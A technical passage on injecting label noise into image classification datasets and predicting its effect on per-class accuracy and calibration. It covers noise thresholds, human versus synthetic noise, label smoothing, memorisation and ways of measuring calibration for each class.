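*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) derives, for several kinds of noise, how much a dataset can take before the most likely recorded label is no longer the most likely true class. Under uniform noise with c classes, the best possible classifier stays the same until the share of wrong labels passes (c − 1)/c, which is 50 per cent for two classes, 90 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. With ten classes, 90 per cent noise amounts to redrawing every label at random, as in the last row of the table above, so the labels contain no information about the true class.

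If each class's errors go evenly to only s other classes, the threshold drops to s/(s + 1). At that noise rate e, the true class's share of the labels, 1 − e, equals each wrong class's share, e/s. The threshold is therefore 50 per cent when all of a class's errors go to one other class, however many classes there are.

This calculation is exact only for inputs that clearly belong to one class. Suppose cats become "dog" at rate e, and an input has clean probabilities a for cat and b for dog, with a the larger. The best guess switches to "dog" at

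e = (a − b)/(2a)

by arithmetic. For the blurred photograph with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, that is 25 per cent. One-way directed noise thus starts to change answers on ambiguous inputs well before it reaches 50 per cent. If cats and dogs swap labels at equal rates, the order of the two changes only at 50 per cent, even for the blurred photograph.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version that also covers instance-dependent noise. When every input has one certain class, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if and only if the true class remains the most common recorded label at every input. When classes may overlap in any way, noise leaves it unchanged only if the errors at each input are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the true label stays the likeliest. The noise rate may vary from input to input, so blurred photographs can have more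 noise without changing the best classifier, as long as the errors favour no particular wrong class.

Their theory rests on a quantity called relative signal strength, which compares the lead of the top class before and after the noise:

M(x) = minⱼ (largest noisy probability − noisy probability of j) / (largest clean probability − clean probability of j)

The minimum runs over the classes j, and 0/0 counts as infinite. For the blurred photograph, 20 per cent uniform noise shrinks the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 0.30 to 0.21 and over "fox" from 0.50 to 0.35. Both ratios are 0.7, so M is 0.7. If the noise instead relabels 30 per cent of cats as "dog", the noisy winner is "dog", so the numerator for "dog" is zero and M is zero.

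Zhu and colleagues show that if a share ε of inputs may have a signal no stronger than κ, then in the worst case no method that learns from the noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below about ε(K − 1)/K. On the other inputs, the excess error shrinks with the number of examples n roughly as 1/(κ√n). Training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit.

Because of the second term, a rare class in a sweep may run short of examples before a common one does, even if its features are just as good. With ten classes and 40 per cent uniform noise, κ is about 0.56, so keeping the same bound takes about 3.2 times as many examples, by direct calculation.

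These thresholds don't show when calibration begins to fail, because uniform noise lowers an ideal model's confidence at levels far below those that change any of its answers. Olmin and Lindsten (2022) also distinguish accuracy from calibration in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, noting that reports of networks being robust to label noise concern accuracy.

### What happened in trained networks

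Oyen and colleagues tested the thresholds on artificial two-dimensional data with up to ten classes and 100 training examples per class. They raised the noise from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 and trained five networks at each setting. Accuracy on clean test labels stayed high until the noise reached roughly the predicted threshold, then fell steeply.

They also varied where in the data the errors fell. The most damaging pattern relabelled the clearest examples, those far from any true boundary, as their second most likely class. It lowered accuracy markedly even at 10 and 20 per cent noise. When a class's errors all fall in one region, a 20 per cent rate for the class can mean a 100 per cent rate in that region, and the model learns a new boundary around it. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the class, correct labels would outnumber them in every region.

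The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. In the "typical images" rows, the label errors are concentrated on images close to the centre of their class. Oyen and colleagues measured closeness with an image hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike, so that the choice of images would not depend on the classifier. CleanLab is a program that removes examples with suspect labels before training.

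| Training | Where the errors fall | Wrong classes per class | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anywhere in the class | 1 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | Anywhere in the class | 5 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary | Typical images | 1 | 76.9 | 59.9 | 35.9 | 16.8 |
| Ordinary | Typical images | 5 | 78.7 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 17.6 |
| CleanLab | Anywhere in the class | 1 | 88.4 | 83.4 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
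| CleanLab | Anywhere in the class | 5 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 50.7 |

With one wrong class, CleanLab loses 62 points between 40 and 60 per cent noise, which lie on either side of the predicted threshold. Ordinary training declines more gradually, losing about 20 points at each step. Memorisation probably explains the difference from the artificial data. Oyen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units on that data, and it has too few weights to store many individual labels. The image network has far more. Where the errors fall also matters less on the photographs than the theory suggests, and hardly at all with one wrong class.

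The shape of a curve depends on the training method as well as the data. If a training pipeline filters out suspect labels, calibration may collapse suddenly near the threshold, when it would not under ordinary training on the same data.

### Injected noise compared with human mistakes

Wei and colleagues built two datasets that allow a direct comparison of human and synthetic label noise. For CIFAR-10N, they paid workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three workers per image. For CIFAR-100N, one worker relabelled each image in a set with 100 classes. They trained the same network on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix.

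| Label set | Wrong labels (%) | Accuracy with human labels (%) | Advantage of synthetic labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9.0 | 87.8 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17.2 | 85.0 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2 | 55.5 | 1.2 |

Training on the original CIFAR-10 labels gave 92.9 per cent accuracy. At a noise rate of 9 per cent, synthetic errors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and human errors by about five. The "worst" set exaggerates ordinary carelessness because it uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one. The small gap on CIFAR-100N shows that the size of the effect differs between datasets.

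The two kinds of error differ because human mistakes depend on the image. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters with similar features and found different patterns of error in different clusters. Some classes are also mislabelled much more often than others. Annotators confuse trucks and automobiles in roughly 25 to 30 per cent of cases. Some "errors" are arguable. In CIFAR-100N, for example, workers often chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the original label is "flatfish".

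In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) studied how networks come to reproduce human labeling errors. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving out different examples each time, and checked whether a network predicted an example's wrong label without having trained on that example. This happened more often with human errors than with matched synthetic ones, which means the networks had learned the mistakes from similar images. The human errors formed tight groups, especially among cats and deer. Workers often labeled one group of deer "horse", and Lim and colleagues suspect that some of these animals are moose.

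They then imitated the pattern by relabelling whole clusters of similar images. At a noise rate of 35 per cent on CIFAR-10, the training methods they tested scored 4.5 to 9 points lower than when the errors were near the decision boundary. This fits Oyen and colleagues' account, in which a high local noise rate creates a false boundary.

*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that real errors lie near the decision boundary, so a model that fits them moves the boundary only slightly and loses less accuracy than with synthetic errors. The paper uses this argument to explain why noise-handling methods bring smaller gains on real datasets than on synthetic ones. The comparison by Wei and colleagues is stronger evidence because it holds the images and the matrix fixed. *AlleNoise* (2024) supports their result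 with text data, since established methods that dealt well with synthetic errors failed on real ones in the same dataset.

The damage also depends on whether the model learns its features from the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues took fixed features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the worst CIFAR-10N labels. The classifier reached 95.7 per cent accuracy. They estimate that noise had destroyed the signal for no more than 4 per cent of inputs, even though 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

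A smooth curve under uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand human labelling mistakes. A tester can reasonably run the full sweep with uniform noise, then add one or two rates of clustered or human noise. Where human labels exist, the tester can lower the noise rate by using them for only a random subset of the images. For example, using CIFAR-10N's "worst" label set, which is about 40 per cent wrong, for half the images gives about 20 per cent noise.

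### Label smoothing as a control

Label smoothing is a common training technique that replaces each definite label with a set of target probabilities over all the classes. With K classes and smoothing rate r, the recorded class gets a target of 1 − r + r/K and every other class gets r/K. For example, with ten classes and r = 0.2, a photograph labelled "deer" has a target of 0.82 for deer and 0.02 for each other class.

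These are also the average targets under uniform noise when the tester redraws 20 per cent of labels from all ten classes. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is linear in the targets, so averaging it over all possible redraws gives exactly the loss with smoothed labels. *To Smooth or Not* (2021) works out a consequence for two classes with noise rate e. If r* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, the best rate for noisy ones is

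(r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

Label noise already smooths the targets to some extent, so the best smoothing rate falls as noise increases. With r* = 0.2, the calculated best rate is 0.11 at 5 per cent noise, zero at 10 per cent and −0.33 at 20 per cent, where a negative rate sharpens the targets.

The equivalence no longer holds when a model can memorise its training labels. In an injection experiment, the tester changes labels once and permanently, so 18 per cent of the deer photographs have a single wrong label with a target of 1. A large network can learn those labels one by one and become confident in them. Smoothing creates no individual wrong labels to learn, and the best fit to any training example has a confidence of 0.82.

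Smoothing can therefore serve as a control that requires only one more training run. The tester trains on clean labels with smoothing r = eK/(K − 1), which matches the average targets at noise rate e. If the deer curve jumps with changed labels but not with smoothing, the lower average target cannot be the reason, and she can look at memorisation or at the particular photographs whose labels changed.

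Many training recipes already include label smoothing, which changes the effective amount of noise. Redrawing 20 per cent of labels and then smoothing at 0.1 gives the same average targets as redrawing 28 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28). In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, accuracy on the first worker's labels was 89.8 per cent with smoothing and 85.0 per cent with ordinary training. A tester should keep the recipe's smoothing setting fixed throughout the sweep and report it.

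### Injecting the noise

The tester sets aside the clean test data, then shuffles the training examples within each class once and gives each a replacement label from the chosen matrix. At 10 per cent noise she changes the first tenth of each list, and at 20 per cent the first fifth. Each wrong label stays the same at all higher rates, so the training labels for two neighbouring points on the curve differ only by the added errors. With instance-dependent noise, she can weight the shuffle to put the chosen inputs nearer the front.

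Changing a fixed number of labels in each class is better than making a separate random draw for each label. In a class of 500 examples, separate draws at 20 per cent would change 100 labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so one class could easily get 18 per cent noise and another 22. The experimenter can also fix how many of the changed labels go to each of the other classes. With 5,000 deer examples and 20 per cent uniform noise, 1,000 labels change, with 111 going to each of eight other classes and 112 to the ninth.

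If she uses one order at all rates and the shuffle happens to put an unusual group of photographs near the front, that group affects every later point on the curve. She therefore repeats the sweep with several shuffles, and trains several networks on each, since networks also vary with their random starting weights. Three shuffles, three training seeds and four rates above zero take 36 runs, plus three with clean labels. A jump that appears with all three shuffles is unlikely to be caused by a few unusual photographs, but if it appears with only one, she should inspect what that shuffle changed.

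For each example, the experimenter should log the original label, the replacement, the shuffle and the lowest noise rate at which the label changes. She can then compute the realised noise matrix from the log and compare it with the intended one. This reveals a transposed matrix or the wrong rate convention before she trains any classifiers.

For uniform noise with ten classes, rates of 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent stay far below the threshold of 90 per cent. The extra point at 5 per cent is useful because a model that starts out overconfident can become underconfident before the rate reaches 10 per cent. Directed noise needs closer spacing. Oyen and colleagues recommend concentrating on rates near the tipping point. For errors towards a single class, that means steps of about 5 points around 50 per cent. If the two classes overlap, the experimenter can put the clean-label model's probabilities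 into the formula (a − b)/(2a) and start the fine steps at the rate where a sizeable share of inputs would switch class.

Any model that follows its training labels will fail on a class once most of that class's labels name one other class, so a collapse at that noise rate is not evidence of fragile features or existing errors. One such rate, for example 60 per cent of deer relabelled as "horse", is still useful for checking the measurement. If the deer curve shows no collapse at that rate, the test set is too small or the calibration measure too coarse to detect one at lower rates.

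## Working out the expected curves before running the test

To tell a collapse from a normal decline, the tester needs an expected curve before training. The noise matrix alone isn't enough to produce one, because two networks trained on the same changed labels can be equally miscalibrated in opposite directions, depending on whether they learned the overall pattern of the labels or memorized each one. The tester can work out the curves for both extremes by hand, and most real training runs fall somewhere between them.

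### Two end states of training

Feng and colleagues analyse both extremes to explain why forward correction, a training method that builds the transition matrix into the loss, fails even when it has the exact matrix. Their analysis of ordinary training, which they included as a comparison, is the relevant part here because an injection test normally uses ordinary training.

In the first end state, the model outputs the noisy posterior at every input. The theorem for this state lets the noise vary from input to input, but assumes that each class keeps its own label more often than it moves to any single other class. Let δ be the ambiguity of an input, the probability that its true class is not the likeliest one. A perfect model trained on clean labels has an accuracy of 1 minus the average δ. A model that fits the noisy posterior loses accuracy only at inputs where the noise changes the likeliest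 label, and there it loses on average at least

max(0, 1 − 2δ).

The blurred photograph, with a 0.6 probability of showing a cat and 0.3 of showing a dog, is such an input if 30 per cent of cat labels are changed to "dog". The model then predicts "dog" with confidence 0.48 but is right only 30 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by 18 points. Its accuracy on similar photographs falls by 30 points, which is more than the minimum loss of 20 points that the theorem guarantees.

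The theorem also states that this model's ECE is above zero. The proof in Feng and colleagues' supplement averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over individual inputs. ECE pools all inputs with the same confidence before measuring the gap, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose two equally common kinds of photograph both get a confidence of 0.8, but the true accuracy is 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other. Noise that meets the theorem's assumption can produce this case, and the ECE is then zero. Uniform noise can't, because it pushes every input's confidence below its accuracy.

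For the second end state, Feng and colleagues imagine a training set that contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single label drawn from its noisy posterior. The model reaches the lowest possible training loss by giving each recorded label a probability of 1. Its confidence is then 1 everywhere, so

ECE = 1 − accuracy.

The accuracy is roughly the probability that the likeliest class keeps its label, multiplied by 1 − δ and averaged over inputs.

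No real dataset contains every input, so this theorem can't show how a memorising network classifies a photograph outside its training set. The exact version of the accuracy formula compares each memorised label with the true label of the same training example, so with no noise it gives 100 per cent accuracy even on ambiguous inputs, where the best possible classifier would make mistakes. This problem disappears if every input clearly belongs to one class, which the calculations below assume unless otherwise stated.

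### Uniform noise at 20 per cent

With 20 per cent uniform noise, a model that fits the noisy posterior gives the true class a probability of 0.8. That class is still the most likely one, so the model is always right. A model that memorises, and handles new inputs as the theorem describes, is always certain but right only 80 per cent of the time. The table adds two models halfway between these. One is halfway on every input, and the other fits the posterior on half of the inputs and has memorised the other half.

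| Model | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the noisy posterior | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Memorises every label | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Halfway on every input | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the inputs in each state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the first two models, although one is underconfident and the other overconfident. It is also zero for the third model, but only because memorisation has cancelled the loss of confidence. The signed gap distinguishes the first two but doesn't reveal the problem in the fourth, so a tester needs both numbers.

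At other noise rates, the gap is −e for the first model and +e for the second, two straight lines from zero. If a model has moved a share t of the way from the first state to the second on every input, its gap is

(2t − 1)e.

A curve can therefore bend sharply just because t changes between two noise levels. A model whose t rises from 0.2 at 10 per cent noise to 0.8 at 20 per cent goes from −6 to +12 points. If this happens in only one class, that class appears to collapse, though its labels may have been fine before the injection.

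The formula also limits how much uniform noise can affect a clean class. For a classifier between the two end states, the gap at 20 per cent noise is between −20 and +20 points. The deer class in the opening example was overconfident by 41 points at that noise rate. Memorisation of the injected labels could account for about half of this overconfidence, so the engineer would have to look for another cause for the rest.

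Ambiguous classes have flatter curves. Olmin and Lindsten prove that uniform noise turns a clean probability g into

(1 − eK/(K − 1)) g + e/(K − 1).

Subtracting g from the noisy posterior gives the gap for a model that fits that posterior, −(eK/(K − 1))(g − 1/K). With ten classes (K = 10) and 20 per cent noise (e = 0.2), the gap is −20 points for a photograph that certainly shows a deer (g = 1), but only about −11 for one with a 60 per cent chance of showing a deer (g = 0.6). A class full of hard photographs would therefore decline more gently than other classes, which a tester could mistake for robustness.

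The sweep by Khan and Misri provides a rough check of the formula for g. Adding the signed gap to the accuracy at each noise level gives a mean confidence of 93.5 per cent with clean labels, then 82.1, 71.2 and 53.8 per cent at 10, 20 and 40 per cent noise. Confidence therefore fell by about 11, 22 and 40 points, while the formula predicts falls of about 9, 18 and 36 points from the clean model's mean confidence. The model was pretrained and made only four passes through the training data, so it had little opportunity to memorise. But the noisy temperature step also lowered its confidence, so the match is weaker evidence about the network's weights than it seems.

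The first model's straight line ends at the threshold for uniform noise, (K − 1)/K, or 90 per cent for ten classes. Just below that rate, the model has a confidence of 0.1 and is always right. Just above it, the true class becomes the least likely label, and the gap jumps from −0.9 to +0.1. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same limit for classifiers whose estimates converge to the noisy posterior. Guarantees for particular networks can be much weaker. One cited in the same paper, for early-stopped networks with a single hidden layer, covers noise only up to 1/(4(K − 1)), or under 3 per cent for ten classes.

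Far beyond the limit, accuracy should be near zero in both end states. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every training image in a ten-class handwritten-digit task a wrong label, and accuracy on clean test digits fell to 0.5 per cent. Ordinary sweeps don't go that far, so the accuracy of a sound ten-class model shouldn't change abruptly at any noise rate the tester is likely to use.

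### Directed noise from class A to class B

Now suppose the tester relabels a share p of the class A examples as class B and leaves all other labels unchanged. The table gives the results for test inputs whose true class is A.

| p | Confidence, fits the noisy posterior | Accuracy | Signed gap | Signed gap, memorises every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
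| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

The model that fits the noisy posterior classifies every A correctly until "B" becomes the more common label for As, and then misclassifies every A. At that point its gap (confidence minus accuracy), which has fallen to −0.5, jumps to +0.5. Oyen and colleagues derived the same 50 per cent threshold for accuracy. The memorising model has no threshold, because it copies individual labels instead of predicting the most common one. It classifies a share 1 − p of the As correctly, with full confidence, so its gap rises in a straight line as p increases.

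The results in this case are therefore the opposite of what the rule under test predicts. A model that has learned exactly what the labels support collapses in one class, while a model that has overfitted as much as possible declines smoothly.

The sign of the gap matters even more here than under uniform noise. Without their signs, the two gap columns are identical, so the class's ECE is p for both models at every noise rate. A tester who plots it will see one straight line that doesn't show the jump.

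The jump comes at a lower noise rate when the errors fall on a recognisable part of the class. Suppose all the relabelled examples come from a distinct group that makes up 40 per cent of class A. When 20 per cent of the whole class is relabelled "B", so is half of the group, and a model that fits the noisy posterior starts to predict "B" for the entire group. The class's gap then jumps from −0.2 to +0.2, at a noise rate that many testers would consider moderate.

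### What happens if the loss function changes

These predictions for the first end state assume training with cross-entropy. Olmin and Lindsten also analyse mean absolute error, which researchers have recommended because evenly spread noise leaves its best solution unchanged. That solution gives the most likely class a probability of 1. It follows that, if the labels are certain, the model's gap stays at zero under uniform noise up to the (K − 1)/K limit. Under directed noise, the gap stays at zero until p reaches 50 per cent and then jumps to +1. On ambiguous inputs, the model is overconfident even without noise. For example, it labels the blurred photograph "cat" with a confidence of 1, although that label is right 60 per cent of the time.

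Mean absolute error doesn't prevent memorisation either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on handwritten digits, with 0, 30 and 50 per cent uniform noise. With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the wrong labels within 500 epochs (passes through the training data), and accuracy on clean test digits fell. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high. But when training with mean absolute error started from the weights learned with cross-entropy, the networks kept the memorised labels and reached a lower training loss than from random weights. The networks had appeared resistant because the optimiser got stuck in a worse solution, so a flat curve under this loss may depend on the starting weights.

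### Whether real networks memorise in this way

The straight-line prediction holds only if a memorising network reproduces the injected errors on inputs it never saw in training. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Distributional Generalization*. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two labels, "animal" and "object", and changed the label of 30 per cent of the cats to "object", so only 3 per cent of all the training labels were wrong. They then trained a large image network until it made no training errors.

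On test images, the network classified roughly 30 per cent of the cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally, even though its training labels did not identify which animals were cats. A model that fitted the noisy posterior would have classified every cat as an animal, since 70 per cent of the training cats had that label.

In their next experiment, which is close to an injection sweep, Nakkiran and Bansal restored the ten classes, relabelled class 0 as class 1 at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained the same kind of network at each rate. The share of class 0 test images that the network classified as class 1 stayed close to the share of class 0 training labels that had been changed. The curve therefore followed the diagonal expected from memorisation, with no step at 50 per cent.

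A more complicated matrix gave a similar result. Half of each class's labels were left unchanged, 20 per cent were switched to one randomly chosen class, and 30 per cent to another. The network's confusion matrix on the test set had nearly the same entries as the noise matrix. Decision trees and kernel methods, which have no layers of learned features, also reproduced structured noise on several datasets.

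Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If 30 per cent of the cats in the training set are labelled "object", the classifier has about a 30 per cent chance of giving a new cat that label, provided that the nearest neighbour of a cat is usually another cat. Similarly, a network reproduces a group's label errors only if it can learn to recognise the group. A weaker, fully connected network failed to reproduce the errors in the cat labels.

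These experiments support the prediction about accuracy but do not test whether confidence stays at 1, because Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the class each network chose. If a memorising network is 90 per cent confident on new inputs at p = 0.2, its gap is +0.1, whereas the straight line gives +0.2. A tester should therefore plot accuracy and mean confidence separately before comparing the gap with either end state.

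Later work suggests that the diagonal holds for only some networks. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) sorts models that fit their training labels exactly into three groups, according to how they perform as the training set grows. Benign models approach the best possible classifier despite the wrong labels, tempered models settle at a higher error, and catastrophic models become useless. The paper finds tempered behaviour in trained networks, with a test error that rises with the noise.

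*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a three-layer network's clean test error was almost linear in the noise rate. Its own analysis of simpler networks finds that overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions increases. A network in the benign regime could memorise every changed label and still classify new inputs correctly, so zero training error doesn't guarantee that test error will rise linearly with the noise rate. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) studies networks with two output classes that fit all their noisy labels, and obtains stronger results when the label flips are independent of the input, as they are with uniform injected noise.

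### Early stopping and ensembles

A network moves from the first end state toward the second mainly as training continues. Olmin and Lindsten describe two phases, in which the model first approaches the noisy posterior and then drifts away as it overfits. They demonstrated the first phase on a small example with two-dimensional points and 20 per cent label noise. With early stopping, the model trained on noisy labels was 98.4 per cent accurate on clean test points, compared with 99.2 per cent for the model trained on clean labels, but its probabilities were visibly less certain.

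Feng and colleagues observed the second phase by training image networks for 800 epochs instead of their standard 120. Even when forward correction used the exact noise matrix, accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training. To get close to the first end state, they froze a pretrained network's features and trained only a linear classifier on top.

Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same change during a single training run. Early on, their network fitted little of the noise in the training set and reproduced equally little of it on the test set. As training continued, the training and test confusion matrices changed together. Stronger regularisation of a kernel classifier had the same effect as stopping early, and brought its predictions closer to those of the best possible classifier.

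A tester who injected the noise can measure how far a run has gone, because she knows which labels she changed. Baygorrea and Gomes use the memorised fraction, which is the share of relabelled training examples for which the model predicts the wrong label it was given. Under 20 per cent uniform noise, this fraction should be near 0 in the first end state and is 1 in the second. It needs a correction under directed noise, because when p passes 50 per cent, a model that fits the noisy posterior answers "B" for every A. The memorised fraction is then 1 although the model has memorised nothing. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore compare it with a chance level, which here is the share of all class A training examples for which the model answers "B", also 1.

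Runs stopped at the same epoch may be at different stages of learning. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a score that is low when predictions are uniform or certain and higher in between. On handwritten digits with up to 40 per cent uniform noise, the score peaked before memorisation began. At higher rates, it peaked while the network was already memorising. When the noise instead relabelled examples as the next class, the score peaked within two epochs. As a stopping rule, it worked about as well as established rules at low noise but much worse at 60 per cent and above.

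Early stopping can also fail because networks do not always fit the right labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse order in networks trained on modular arithmetic and in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Both results used full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole dataset. Most developers train on small batches, but a tester with a small dataset may use full batches, and her early-stopped model could then be nearer to the second end state than she expects.

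Combining several trained models in an ensemble moves the prediction back toward the first end state. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 kernel classifiers on samples of 5,000 digits, with 40 per cent of zeros relabelled as ones. Each classifier fitted its own noisy labels exactly. Across the ensemble, the share of votes for each class differed from the noisy posterior by only 0.036 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks and decision trees, changing only the random seed sometimes had a similar effect.

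If a tester combines repeated runs by averaging the predictions of several memorising networks and then measuring calibration, she may turn a straight line into a step at 50 per cent. She can avoid this by measuring each network first and then averaging the curves.

### Existing errors and limited data

So far class A has had clean labels before the injection. Suppose instead that a share r of its examples already carry the label "B", with nothing in the images to show which ones. For a typical A, the label "A" then leads "B" by (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r. Uniform noise shrinks every difference between two probabilities by the same factor, so the lead becomes

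(1 − 2r)(1 − eK/(K − 1)).

If r is below one half, the lead stays positive until the noise reaches (K − 1)/K. Existing errors therefore don't cause a model that fits the noisy posterior to collapse under uniform noise, but they do shift the start of the curve. With r = 0.2 and ten classes, the model is underconfident by 20 points before the tester injects any noise, by 36 points at 20 per cent noise and by 51 at 40 per cent. For a clean class, the figures would be 0, 20 and 40, so the two curves get closer as the noise increases.

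That comparison requires clean test labels. If 20 per cent of the test As are also mislabelled "B", the measured accuracy is only 0.8, so the gaps shrink to 0, −16 and −31 points, and the badly labelled class looks better calibrated than the clean one.

Under directed noise, existing label errors make the jump come earlier. If a share r of class A is already mislabelled "B" and the tester moves a share p of the remaining "A" labels to "B", the model changes its answer when (1 − r)(1 − p) falls below one half. With r = 0.2 this happens at 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a clean class. Genuine ambiguity between A and B in the same proportions would move the jump to the same place, so the tester can't tell from the position alone which is present.

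All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, a small lead can disappear by chance. Classifiers that take a vote among the nearest training examples are a convenient model of this. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) assumes that trained networks behave similarly and compares their accuracy with curves derived for neighbour votes. For image networks, these curves are only a first-order approximation, but they sometimes capture how accuracy falls as noise rises.

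Take a vote among 25 neighbours that all truly belong to class A, with ten classes and 60 per cent uniform noise. If r = 0.2, each neighbour has a probability of 0.333 of carrying the label "A" and 0.133 of carrying "B". On average, A leads by 25 × 0.2 = 5 votes. The variance of the lead is

25 × (0.333 + 0.133 − 0.2²) ≈ 10.7,

which gives a standard deviation of about 3.3. A lead of zero is then 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the normal approximation gives B about a 6 per cent chance of outvoting A. With r = 0, the average lead is 8.3 votes, the standard deviation is 3.0 and the chance is 0.3 per cent. The same calculation at other noise rates gives the following chances.

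| Uniform noise | No existing errors | 20% of class A already labelled "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 40% | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 80% | 15% | 27% |

The other eight classes can outvote A as well. At 60 per cent noise, adding the chances that each class outvotes A gives a total error rate of at most about 14 per cent with existing errors and 2 per cent without. The class with existing errors starts to lose accuracy at lower noise rates, but gradually, and accuracy barely changes within the usual range of 0 to 40 per cent.

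A smaller class starts to lose accuracy sooner. By exact calculation, with five neighbours and 40 per cent noise, B has a 10 per cent chance of outvoting A if r = 0.2 and a 1 per cent chance if r = 0. With 25 neighbours and r = 0.2, the chance is 1 per cent. A rare class with clean labels can therefore decline like a common class with many wrong labels. If the suspect class is also the smallest, the tester can reduce the other classes to its size and repeat the sweep before drawing conclusions about its labels.

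### Expected curves by noise type and training

The final table gives the expected signed gap for test examples whose true class is A, assuming ten classes, plenty of data, clean test labels and inputs that clearly belong to one class. The first column of predictions applies to networks that stopped early, classifiers on fixed pretrained features, and ensembles. The last column applies to a single network that has reached zero training error, provided its confidence on new inputs is close to 1. If the memorised fraction is between 0 and 1, the curve should fall between these two. For uniform noise, e stays below 90 per cent. In the last row, the noise rate is the share of the whole class that changes label.

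| Injected noise | Fits the noisy posterior (cross-entropy) | Best solution under mean absolute error | Memorises every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform at rate e | Straight line down to −e | Flat at 0 | Straight line up to +e |
| Uniform, 20% of A already labelled "B" | Straight line from −0.20 to −0.51 at e = 40% | Flat at 0 | Straight line from +0.20 to +0.51 at e = 40% |
| Directed from A to B | Down to −0.5, jump to +0.5 at 50%, then up to +1 | Flat at 0, jump to +1 at 50% | Straight line up to +1 |
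| Directed from A to B, 20% of A already labelled "B" | From −0.2 to −0.5, jump to +0.5 at 37.5%, then up to +1 | Flat at 0, jump to +1 at 37.5% | Straight line from +0.2 to +1 |
| Directed from A to B, all within a distinct 40% of A | Down to −0.2, jump to +0.2 at 20%, then up to +0.4 | Flat at 0, jump to +0.4 at 20% | Straight line up to +0.4 |

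## Measuring calibration for each class and deciding whether it collapsed

The expected curves in the last table are for test examples whose true class is A. A tester could instead group predictions by the class the model chose, or track the probability the model gives to class A on every input. These methods can identify different classes as faulty, so she has to choose one before concluding that a class has collapsed.

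### Three ways to split calibration by class

Grouping by predicted class is closest to what a user needs. Someone who receives the answer "deer" with confidence 0.8 wants to know how often such answers are right, not how often the model is right at 0.8 across all classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call a model top-label calibrated when the match holds for every answer c and every confidence h:

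P(true class = c | answer c, confidence h) = h

They show with a small example that the ordinary pooled ECE doesn't measure this. A model diagnoses two equally common kinds of patient, always with confidence 0.6. Its diagnosis of disease 1 is right 20 per cent of the time, and its diagnosis of disease 2 is always right. The pooled accuracy is 60 per cent, so the ECE is zero, even though the confidence in each diagnosis is off by 40 points.

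A milder version occurs in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas examined a ResNet-50's predictions on CIFAR-10 with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. The overall accuracy of these predictions was close to their mean confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Across four networks, the ECE computed separately by predicted class was often two to three times the pooled ECE. The name "top-label calibration error" can mislead, because Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) use it for the pooled measure in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.

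Classwise ECE ignores which answer the model chose. It takes the probability of one class on every input and compares it with how often that class is the true one. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, defines the error for a single class j as

class-j-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − pₘ|

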